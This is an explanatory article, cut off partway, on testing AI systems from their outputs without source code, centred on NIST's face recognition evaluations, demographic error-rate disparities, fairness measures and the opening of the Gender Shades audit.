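# Testing and certifying AI systems without their source code: facial recognition and other cases

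## What it means to test an AI system without its source code

Testing an AI system without its source code means giving the system inputs, recording its outputs and judging it on those outputs alone. Source code is the human-readable instructions from which programmers build a program. A tester of face recognition software, for example, can run thousands of pairs of photographs through it and count how often it wrongly matches photographs of two different people. Engineers call this black-box testing. It can measure how accurate a product is and whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and testers also use it to look for unsafe behaviour in systems such as chatbots. According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run independent evaluations of face recognition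 products since 2000.

People disagree about whether testing a system's outputs is enough, partly for commercial reasons, since developers treat their code as a trade secret. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, asked the European Union in its *Digital simplification package* (2025) to delete the parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that let authorities obtain source code. It argued that authorities lack the means to guard the code, and that a leak could expose security holes or give competitors the code. The software industry group BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the European Commission that access to source code adds no value, but gave no evidence. It said officials can learn what they need by other means, such as a controlled application programming interface (API), through which an outside program sends queries and receives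 answers. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes Google's claim and calls it unsubstantiated.

Buyers, regulators and the people whom an AI system judges want proof that does not rest on the developer's word. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) lists dismissal from a job and false detention as possible results of a mistaken match. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), a policy document from the US government agency NTIA, says that some outside evaluations need no help from the developer, but that thorough ones sometimes require documentation, data, code and models. Commenters told the agency that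 the lack of such access was one of the main barriers to holding AI developers to account. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that testing through an API misses some of the gravest risks, and that evaluators need access to the model's weights and the computers that host it.

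These groups are partly talking past one another, because a demand for "the code" can be a demand for several different things.

### What people mean by "the code"

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern face recognition and chatbots, turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. It multiplies the numbers that make up a photograph by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the results to the next stage. Programmers do not choose those other numbers, which engineers call weights. A training process sets them. Four separate things are therefore in play:

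- The training code runs examples through the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them.
- The code that runs the finished model loads the weights and applies them to new inputs. Around the network sits ordinary software that does jobs such as cropping a photograph or comparing a score with a cut-off.
- The weights are the learned numbers, often many millions of them. They fix most of what the network does.
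- The training data are the examples, such as labelled photographs, from which the weights come.

Industry groups and the European Commission also distinguish source code from other parts of an AI system. In a footnote, DIGITALEUROPE defines source code as the human-readable instructions and algorithms, and expressly excludes weights, training datasets, documentation and logs. BSA separately objects to handing over weights, arguing that they are core proprietary assets, that thieves and hostile states want them, and that anyone who holds them can retrain the model for other purposes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission may examine general-purpose models, lists source code, weights and hosting infrastructure as different kinds of access. A right to inspect "source code" in DIGITALEUROPE's sense would cover neither the weights nor the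 training data, which matter most to how a neural network treats different people.

Suppose an inspector obtains all the code of a face recognition product and wants to know whether the product is biased. The code would give the number and order of the network's stages and the rule for adjusting the weights. It would contain no line about race or sex, because the product can make more mistakes about one group than another without one. A developer could train the same code on two different collections of photographs and get two products that make mistakes about different people.

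There is some evidence that this happens. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) report that most algorithms produced many false matches among East Asian faces, while a number of algorithms from developers in China produced few. They use the developer's location as a stand-in for the mix of faces in the training photographs, but say they did not try to establish causes. NIST's later *FRTE Demographics* page names under-representation of a group in the training data as a possible reason for more false matches in that group.

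Having the weights as well as the source code would help less than one might expect, because the weights are unlabelled numbers. Researchers have tools for identifying which concepts a network represents internally, but Casper and colleagues, who favour using them, concede that they are imperfect and still being developed. To compare a facial recognition system's accuracy across groups, someone with the code, weights and data would still have to run photographs of people from each group through the system and count the errors. The industry groups have a fair argument on this narrow point.

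The argument applies only to learned behaviour. Programmers also write rules by hand, and these can block certain inputs, apply a different cut-off to certain users, or change what the product does under test conditions. Someone reading the code can find such a rule directly, but a tester who never tries the right input may never see its effect. Relatedly, Casper and colleagues point out that a tester who sees only outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

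### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues classify access by what the tester can do. With black-box access, the tester designs inputs, submits them and analyses the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system. The tester can read the weights, record the values the network computes while producing an answer (its activations), calculate how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result (its gradients), and train the model further to see what hidden abilities appear. Grey-box access gives the tester some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word.

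They also describe what they call de facto white-box access. The tester can run any analysis on the model's internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. This is meant to address concerns about leaks.

Outside-the-box access means access to information about how the developer made the system and how customers use it. This includes documentation, training data, internal test results and, in this scheme, source code. Source code is included because, for a neural network, it is mostly a record of how the developer produced the model. Such information helps a tester decide what to test. For example, if the people who supplied or labelled the training data came from a narrow group, a tester can check for biases that group might have passed on.

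The categories combine freely. A tester can have black-box access to a model along with extensive documentation, or have the weights without knowing where the training data came from. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit.

### Tests, audits and certificates

A test produces a measurement, for example that a product wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people. It does not determine whether that rate is good enough. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether a system meets a stated standard or claim, and may use test results, documents, interviews or code. In certification, an authorised body formally states that a named version of a product meets a stated standard. The version matters because retraining a network changes its weights, and may change its error rates, while the product's name stays the same.

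Companies have an interest in letting people confuse the three. Grother and colleagues state that naming a commercial product in their results implies no recommendation or endorsement by NIST, so a high place in a NIST table is not a NIST certificate. They also observed in 2019 that no one had ever formally specified how large a difference between demographic groups would be tolerable for any biometric application. Without such a limit, a laboratory could measure bias precisely but would have no standard for certifying a system.

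In practice, tests and audits sometimes overlap. Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, examined a live face recognition product for the police in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It reported error rates and then judged them against criteria for equal treatment. One of its reference points was police guidance that false alerts should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most operations.

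### How a face recognition system compares two photographs

Face recognition asks whether two images show the same person. It differs from software that estimates age or sex from a single image, which uses other machinery and makes other errors. Grother and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service describe much the same sequence of steps:

1. A face detector finds the face in each photograph. If it finds none, for example because the light is too dim, the process stops there.
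2. A neural network converts each face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. The developer has trained the network on photographs labelled by person, but in use it mostly handles faces that were not among them.
3. A comparison step takes the two vectors and produces a similarity score. A higher score means that the vectors are more alike.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold. At or above it, the system reports a match; below it, no match.

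Each developer defines its own scale for the score, so a threshold for one product is meaningless for another. The National Physical Laboratory's main results for the Corsight product used thresholds between 45 and 63, while its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 for another company's software. The operator usually chooses the threshold, so two police forces can get different error rates from identical software.

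Verification, or one-to-one comparison, runs these steps once, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares one photograph, the probe image, with a gallery of N stored photographs and returns the best candidates. Some police investigators set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review. Every search for someone absent from the gallery then produces false candidates, and the outcome depends on the reviewer.

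### Four error rates

A face recognition system can fail in two opposite ways, which is why NIST's Patrick Grother told Route Fifty that no single percentage can state its accuracy. For one-to-one comparison the two rates are:

- False match rate (FMR) = wrongly reported matches ÷ all comparisons of two different people.
- False non-match rate (FNMR) = wrongly reported non-matches ÷ all comparisons of a person with himself or herself.

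For searches of a gallery, the National Physical Laboratory uses a corresponding pair:

- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches that return a candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the gallery.
- True positive identification rate (TPIR) = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the gallery.

TPIR measures successes, so higher is better, unlike the other three measures. Which error matters more depends on the use. On a phone, a false non-match means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a search for suspects, a false match can lead to a false accusation.

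Gallery size has a strong effect on FPIR, because each stored photograph is another chance for a false match. If a search amounts to N independent comparisons, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

When NIST compares false matches across groups, it sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. At that rate, about 3 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery would return a false match if the gallery held 1,000 photographs, and about 26 per cent if it held 10,000. NIST cautions that this calculation fails for some search algorithms because they do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Testers have to measure the false positive identification rate of those algorithms directly.

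### An invented example

Suppose a bank uses face verification to let customers into their accounts. A laboratory tests the product on two groups of people. It runs 1,000,000 comparisons between images of different people, 900,000 within group A and 100,000 within group B. It also runs 10,000 comparisons between images of the same person, 9,000 for group A and 1,000 for group B. The bank has set the threshold at 0.80, and the laboratory also tests 0.70 and 0.90.

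| Threshold | FMR, everyone | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.109% | 0.01% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0109% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 8% |

At the bank's setting, the product makes 1,090 false matches in a million comparisons. The vendor could truthfully advertise that it tells different people apart 99.89 per cent of the time. But 1,000 of the 1,090 errors come from group B, which supplied a tenth of the comparisons. An impostor who tries the account of a customer in the same group succeeds once in 10,000 attempts in group A and once in 100 in group B. The overall figure looks good mainly because most of the comparisons come from group A.

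Raising the threshold to 0.90 cuts false matches tenfold in both groups, but the product then turns away 8 per cent of the bank's genuine customers instead of 2 per cent. Lowering it to 0.70 has the opposite effect. No threshold in the table closes the gap in false matches between the groups, because the product gives pairs of different people in group B higher similarity scores than pairs of different people in group A.

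Real products have the same trade-off between errors. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Corsight system with a gallery of 180,000 images, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 lowered the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 1.2 per cent to zero, but also lowered the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 93.8 to 83.1 per cent.

The bank could set a separate threshold for each group. With 0.70 for group A and 0.90 for group B, both groups have an FMR of 0.1 per cent, but the product now rejects 8 per cent of genuine customers in group B and only 0.5 per cent in group A. The inequality has moved from false matches to false rejections. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for comparing groups' false negative rates at an equal false positive rate, because nearly all working systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone. A study of the bank's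 product that used this method would find that it rejects genuine customers in group B sixteen times as often as those in group A. At the single threshold the bank actually uses, the product rejects both groups equally often, and the study would miss the real disparity, which is in false matches. Grother and colleagues therefore ask for both error rates, for every group, at the threshold in use.

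Everything in the table comes from outputs. The laboratory found the hundredfold gap without the source code, but it needed photographs reliably labeled by identity and group, and it could not tell from the table why the gap exists.

### Four questions to ask of any test

The same four questions apply to a face recognition product, a breath tester and a language model: what did the evaluators test, what access did they have, what did they find, and what could they not have found?

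A test often covers less than a headline suggests. A laboratory may have tested only an algorithm, while the public encounters a whole system that includes a camera, a threshold, a gallery and a person who acts on the result. Or it may have tested a prototype. Grother and colleagues note that the algorithms developers sent to NIST were not necessarily available as finished products. The tester's access should be described just as carefully, because "independent audit" can mean anything from a few hundred queries to months with the weights and training records. Each finding should be reported with the type of error counted, the groups compared and the threshold at which it holds.

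People most often skip the last question. If the laboratory in the example had run only 100 comparisons within group B at a threshold of 0.90, it would have had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no false matches, and might have reported that the group had no problem. Testing more photographs would fix this, but it would not reveal a failure that appears only on inputs nobody thought to try. As Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries cannot by itself guarantee how a black-box system will behave on other inputs; the tester must also make assumptions about how the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

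## NIST's tests of face recognition algorithms

Much of the evidence that testers can judge an AI product from its outputs comes from NIST's work on face recognition. For years NIST ran these tests as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), in rounds two to four years apart. In 2017 it switched to continuous testing, starting with one-to-one verification. According to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*, developers could submit software at any time, but at most once every 120 days, and NIST would post each result as soon as it was ready.

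In 2023 NIST split the programme in two, as Biometric Update's *Idemia asserts top results for biometric performance across modalities in NIST tests* reported. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that identifies who is in an image, and includes verification, gallery searches and telling twins apart. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that works out other things about an image, such as the person's age, the photograph's quality, or whether someone has blended two faces into one to deceive a passport office. People had often confused the two kinds of software. In 2019 Grother and colleagues complained that critics of face recognition were citing studies of programs that guess a person's sex.

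### How NIST runs a test

NIST calls each submission an "algorithm", although it is complete software containing a trained neural network. A verification test goes roughly as follows.

1. NIST publishes an interface, a specification of the functions that the software must provide. One function turns a photograph into a template, the file that holds the feature vector. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. NIST also sets time limits: one version of the interface allows 1.5 seconds to process a photograph and a ten-thousandth of a second to compare two templates.
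2. The developer compiles the software into a library, a file of machine instructions that another program can call. The 2012 edition of NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, for example, asked for a library that NIST could link to its own C++ test program. The source code stays with the developer.
3. The developer signs the library digitally, encrypts it and sends it in. The signature shows NIST who sent the file, and the encryption keeps others from reading it on the way.
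4. NIST runs the library on its own computers, on photographs the developer has never seen, and records the scores.
5. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, so that it can compare algorithms with different scales.
6. NIST publishes the error rates under the developer's name and the version of the algorithm.

The software has to run without the developer's help, so the submission must include the network's weights. NIST therefore has the weights but does not use them. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation on the state of the field, Grother (2026) describes the tests as "black box" and "IP-protecting", meaning that they protect the developers' intellectual property.

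Any organisation in the world may take part in NIST's verification test free of charge, according to its *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. The software company Neurotechnology counts 451 developers in the current verification table, which lists one algorithm for each. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that newcomers to the search test must now first reach a minimum accuracy in verification.

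### What the procedure prevents and what it takes on trust

Keeping the photographs secret stops developers from training on them. A network that has already seen the test images can score well by having learned those particular faces, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it will recognize other people. Developers can still tune their software to the hidden photographs by submitting a new version every few months and keeping the changes that improved the last result, but this is slow because each round gives them only a handful of published error rates.

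The procedure also makes bad results hard to hide. A company that tests its own product can run ten trials and advertise only the best one, but companies that enter NIST's tests give NIST permission to publish the outcome. They can still choose which results to advertise. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that Idemia, a French supplier, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most of the search scenarios, including all those using mugshots. Anyone can look up the remaining scenarios in NIST's tables, and a regulator can compare the tables with a vendor's advertising.

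NIST cannot tell whether customers receive the algorithm it tested. A company could submit its best research prototype and sell something older or something that needs less computing power. The time limits rule out extremely slow software, but a second and a half per photograph still allows a slower network than a busy camera system might use.

This matters even if nobody is dishonest, because customers keep old versions for years. A police force running ten-year-old software learns little from its supplier's latest ranking. Grother illustrates the risk with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms submitted in 2024 and 2025 by Idemia and a US company, Paravision, matched the photographs with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2014, by NEC and Cogent, failed to match them.

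A buyer could close this gap more directly by comparing checksums than by reading the source code. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents. If the checksum of the installed software matched that of the file NIST tested, the files would be the same. The buyer would still have to check the threshold and other settings.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

NIST's best-known use of this procedure is the 2019 study by Grother and colleagues, which measured how error rates vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They tested 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. Photographs in the first three collections mostly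 met official standards for portraits, but the border pictures did not, because officers had to take them quickly and in poor conditions.

The mugshot collection recorded each person's race. The other collections recorded only country of birth, so the team limited its analysis of them to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

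Most of the algorithms made more errors on some groups than on others. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

In the application portraits, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and the rates for Black and Asian people were also elevated. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and old people had more than the middle-aged.

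Some of the Chinese algorithms that made few false matches among East Asian faces did better on those faces than on white faces. This shows that a group's faces do not make high error rates unavoidable.

For one-to-many searches, the team used only a set of 1.6 million mugshots from the FBI. NIST set the thresholds so that 0.3, 3 or 30 per cent of searches for white men who were not in the gallery returned a false match, then tested the other groups at the same thresholds. Many algorithms had higher false positive rates for Black women, but with a few of the most accurate ones the team could not detect a difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as developers of algorithms with stable false positive rates.

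### The dispute over "undetectable" differences

Industry groups were quick to cite this last finding. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that NIST accepts entries from anyone, including small research groups whose software has never been used outside the laboratory. The worst algorithms failed to match up to 99 per cent of photographs of the same person, while the best failed on fewer than 1 per cent, for Black women and white men alike. A statement about "face recognition" that combines their results describes no real product. NIST likewise declined to average its results across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

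The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that bias is not inherent in the technology, because NIST found six suppliers that had apparently eliminated it. It adds that the best-known US government systems already use some of the best-performing suppliers.

The argument against inherent bias is good, because a single algorithm with equal error rates refutes the claim that no algorithm can have them, and a tester can establish this from outputs alone. It supports much less about the products people actually encounter. Most algorithms in the study showed differences, so these were exceptions. NIST found the result in searches of posed mugshots, with a threshold in place. "Undetectable" differences are too small for this test to detect, but they may not be zero. Equal false positive rates above a threshold don't help police investigators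 who search without one.

Critics of the tests have focused on the photographs. Canmetin and colleagues objected in Tech Policy Press that NIST's images are too clean to represent real use. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of NIST slides from December 2025, replies that high false positive rates can occur without poor photographs, because NIST's tests found them with well-lit, front-facing portraits.

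This shows that bad cameras are not the only cause of the differences. It does not support the industry's case, which requires that an algorithm that treats groups equally on mugshots also do so on blurred frames from security cameras. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. NIST says that poor photographs may make the differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers have not yet fully worked out the effect.

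Accuracy falls when photographs are unposed. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99 per cent accurate when they compared a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph. None reached 99 per cent when comparing an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk. The critics have the stronger argument here, because the "undetectable" result has not been shown to hold for photographs taken on the street.

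### From one comparison to a search

Another response to the study was that the false match rates were too small to worry about. The Security Industry Association (2020) noted that only 4 of 116 verification algorithms had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any demographic group in the mugshots. This is much more reassuring for a phone checking its owner's face than for a search of a large gallery.

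If a search amounts to N independent comparisons with strangers, the chance that all of them stay below the threshold is (1 − FMR)^N, and the search returns a false match in every other case:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If a gallery holds 100,000 people and the false match rate is one in a million, the chance that a search returns no false match is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 90.5 per cent. About 9.5 per cent of searches therefore return a false match. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, at one in 100,000, the share rises to 63 per cent. Most searches for members of that group would point to an innocent person, even though the false match rate is only 0.001 per cent. With a false match rate of 1 per cent, the industry group's yardstick, a gallery of only 100 people is enough to reach 63 per cent.

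When the result is small, the formula is close to a simple multiplication, N × FMR. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses this to deal with galleries that contain several groups. For a person from group i,

FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁n₁ + FMRᵢ₂n₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, and FMRᵢ₁ is the rate at which the software confuses someone from group i with someone from group 1.

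NIST gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. Although the gallery holds fewer women, the formula gives a false positive rate of 20 per cent for women (about 18 per cent by the exact calculation) and 0.8 per cent for men.

The number of people wrongly matched also depends on whom the operator searches for. If police photograph one neighbourhood far more often than another, its residents will get more false matches even when the algorithm has the same error rate for everybody.

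NIST also measures searches directly. Its current demographic test uses a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. NIST searches this gallery with 858,098 better photographs from visa-style applications. For each algorithm, it sets the threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match.

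At the setting that gave Eastern European women a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40 per cent of searches. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Both developers could truthfully quote a customer in Warsaw a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent for local women.

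Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. An East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances to match a stranger from her own group. NIST adjusts for this by dividing a group's false positive rate by the number of its members in the gallery. After this adjustment, the software was about 60 times as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two Eastern European women, though the approximation is rough at false positive rates this high.

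These formulas do not fit what NIST calls "a significant minority" of search algorithms. Some of these algorithms arrange the gallery beforehand into a structure that lets them skip most comparisons. Others adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery. For example, if a probe image scores high against many strangers, the software can lower all of that image's scores.

Some algorithms of this kind keep a constant false positive rate as the gallery grows, although the formula predicts a steep rise. The adjustment also shrinks the differences between groups, because it makes matching stricter for faces that resemble many others. This probably explains the "undetectable" results of 2019, since the algorithms that produced them also had false positive rates that barely changed with the size of the gallery. One-to-one verification software has no gallery to adjust against, so a buyer cannot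 assume that its differences between groups are as small as those of the same company's one-to-many software.

The choice of threshold determines how these error rates affect people. Operators often use a threshold that their supplier recommends, usually based on trials with the supplier's own photographs. If the people in those trials differ from the people the operator searches for, false matches will be more common than the operator expects. NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate. This protects that group from false matches but causes more missed matches for everyone.

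### Putting inequality into one number

In 2019 Grother and colleagues admitted that their tests gave developers little reason to care about demographic differences. Companies competed mainly to reduce false negatives overall. NIST planned to start publishing figures that would push developers towards equal false positive rates across demographic groups. In 2022 it released NISTIR 8429, a report on how to summarise demographic differences.

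NIST's present verification table divides people into 50 groups by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, NIST measures how often the software confuses two people from the same group. This is a harder test than comparing people paired at random. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which false positives were about a hundred times more common between people of the same age, sex and race than between random pairs. A vendor who tests on random pairs will therefore get a much lower false positive rate.

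The table then condenses the 50 false match rates into several summary measures, including these:

- The worst-to-best ratio is the highest rate divided by the lowest.
- The ratio to the geometric mean is the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates. To get the geometric mean of n rates, one multiplies them together and takes the nth root.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is based on the differences between every pair of groups. In its standard form it is the average absolute difference divided by twice the average rate. Zero means that all groups have the same rate.

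An international standard from 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, requires the last two. The three measures need not agree. The table below shows three invented algorithms, P, Q and R, each tested on four groups.

| Algorithm | False matches per million comparisons, by group | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| Q | 10, 10, 10, 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.52 |
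| R | 1, 1, 100, 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.49 |

Algorithm Q comes first on the worst-to-best ratio, second on the ratio to the geometric mean and last on the Gini coefficient. The worst-to-best ratio uses only the two extremes. P scores badly on it because one group has an unusually low error rate, which harms nobody. The ratio is also unstable, because the lowest rate may be based on a handful of false matches, and one more or fewer could change the result a great deal. The geometric mean includes all groups, but very low rates reduce it sharply, which makes R's ratio worse. The Gini coefficient depends on the absolute size of the gaps and is highest for Q, where one group suffers most of the errors.

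None of the three scores shows how many errors the software makes, because all of them would stay the same if every rate for algorithm P were a thousand times higher. NIST therefore also lists the worst rate for any group, and an overall false non-match rate so that readers can start with the more accurate algorithms. The worst rate is probably the most useful column for a bank worried about impostors.

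Vendors can benefit, deliberately or not, from the choice of fairness measure. Idemia has claimed the fairest verification algorithm among the 100 most accurate, according to Biometric Update. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* claims the lowest worst-case false match rate in the world in June 2023, "by a substantial margin". Both claims can be true, because the algorithm with the smallest gap between groups may not have the lowest false match rate for the worst-off group. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners which found that no single fairness measure is reliable. A certificate of fairness would therefore have to name the measure used, and someone would have to justify that choice.

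### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best algorithms have become much better at recognizing faces turned away from the camera. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of his face. In about 2023, 15 algorithms could rank the right portrait first, with a high score, even when he had turned his head 60 degrees from the camera. In 2026, ten algorithms did so from a photograph in full profile. Searches for one man are no substitute for a large test, but they illustrate how much has changed since developers needed a passport-style photograph.

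Competition at the top is close. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes shrinking gaps between vendors in the August search results. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, appeared near the top a month later.

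The differences between groups have lasted longer than the rankings. Demographic disparities persisted in the September 2026 verification results, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. NIST's own presentations give some idea of their size:

- Innovatrics, a Slovak company, has a verification algorithm that NIST tested at a threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. NIST measured a rate of about 1 in 16,000 for men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, 1 in 200 for women aged 20 or under born in Kenya, and 1 in 72 for women over 65 born in Nigeria. The last rate is more than 200 times the first.
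- Clearview AI, a US company that sells face searches to the police, submitted a search algorithm in February 2024. Grother tried it on a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. Ten years after the gallery photograph, it missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men who had been in their early teens at the time. It did best on people who were between 30 and 60. Grother compares it with algorithms from NEC and Idemia, and remarks that some algorithms do much better than others.
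- In Grother's presentation, a search algorithm that he does not name in the text returned a false match in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women.

All three groups in the Innovatrics figures had false match rates above the nominal 1 in 33,000, even the Polish men, who had the lowest rate. The Clearview figures concern a different error and a different kind of group, so a table of false positives by race would not have shown them. Someone choosing software to look for missing children would need the Clearview figures far more than the Innovatrics ones.

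Since 2019, some developers have reduced the differences in their algorithms' error rates between demographic groups, and NIST describes certain algorithms as insensitive to demographics. Summarizing the field as a whole, NIST says that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors on some groups than others.

### What NIST could learn about causes

A tester who cannot look inside a system can still learn something about why it fails by changing the inputs and watching how the errors change. NIST did this by comparing photographs of different quality. With good portraits from immigration applications, false negatives were so rare that the team had difficulty measuring any difference between groups. False negatives rose when the same algorithms had to match those portraits with pictures taken hurriedly at border crossings.

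Black people had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest in the border pictures. The comparison is imperfect because the populations differ, but it suggests that photography is responsible for much of the problem. According to NIST, poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera that isn't adjusted for a very tall or very short person captures the face at an angle.

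The algorithms produced more false negatives on mugshots of Asian people and American Indians, but Grother and colleagues noted that this might have nothing to do with race. Faces change with age, and the two photographs of each person may have been taken further apart in time for some groups than for others.

The same approach showed that an algorithm given a tiny picture, 32 pixels by 24, can return a high similarity score with a photo of a different person. Grother recommends keeping such images out of the software. Someone reading the source code might notice that nothing in it rejects small pictures, but they would have to test one to find out that the network produces false matches.

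False positive rates varied between groups even when the photographs were excellent, so poor photography could not be the main cause. The most likely explanation was how developers had trained their networks. The low error rates of Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces supported this explanation. When NIST released the study, Grother called them "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes".

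NIST has since grown more confident, and in its December 2025 slides it says outright that false positive rates vary because developers neither train on diverse faces nor train their networks to equalise the rates. Both reasons are plausible, but NIST cannot distinguish between them from its tests, because it has seen neither the training photographs nor the training code. A Chinese developer may have used more East Asian faces, set a different training goal, or designed the network differently, and any of these could produce the same scores. The 2019 team also did not try to relate errors to skin tone, which would have required another algorithm to estimate skin tone from the photographs, and that algorithm might have had its own biases.

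When there is an explanation, it has sometimes come from the developer. Idemia's search algorithm was one of those with no detectable differences in 2019, and the company had publicly described how it achieved this. NIST could confirm the effect from the algorithm's outputs, but the explanation of the method came from the company.

To test the training-data explanation properly, researchers would have to run a developer's training code on two collections of faces and compare the results. Grother and colleagues ran the algorithms exactly as the developers had submitted them, without retraining them.

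The cause of an error matters most to whoever has to fix it. An airport can buy better lamps if it learns that bad lighting causes its false negatives. If its false positives come from the training data, the airport can raise the threshold or change supplier, but only the developer can retrain the network.

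## Audits from outside: Gender Shades, Amazon and IntelliVision

NIST can test only the software that developers send it, and some products are never sent. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a 2019 post by Amazon's cloud-computing division, says that nobody can download the company's face service, Rekognition, to test it elsewhere. Outsiders can still test such a service as customers. They pay the ordinary price to send photographs through its API, then count the mistakes in the results.

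### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), by two researchers at MIT and Microsoft, is the best-known audit of this kind. It measured how often three commercial services were wrong about whether a person in a photograph was a man or a woman. The services did not identify anyone or compare faces, so NIST would class this as face analysis, not face recognition. Amazon later emphasized this distinction.

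Buolamwini and Gebru first needed new photographs because lighter-skinned people made up 80 and 86 per cent of two existing test sets, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of one of them. A service could misclassify most of those women and still score well overall. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin towards the light or dark end of the human range. The portraits also make an easy test because the sitters face the camera in reasonable light.

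Three people labelled each portrait by sex, using names, titles and appearance, and by skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. The researchers then divided the scale into two halves, lighter and darker, so that a one-step error would seldom matter. About 270 of the 1,270 portraits showed darker-skinned women.

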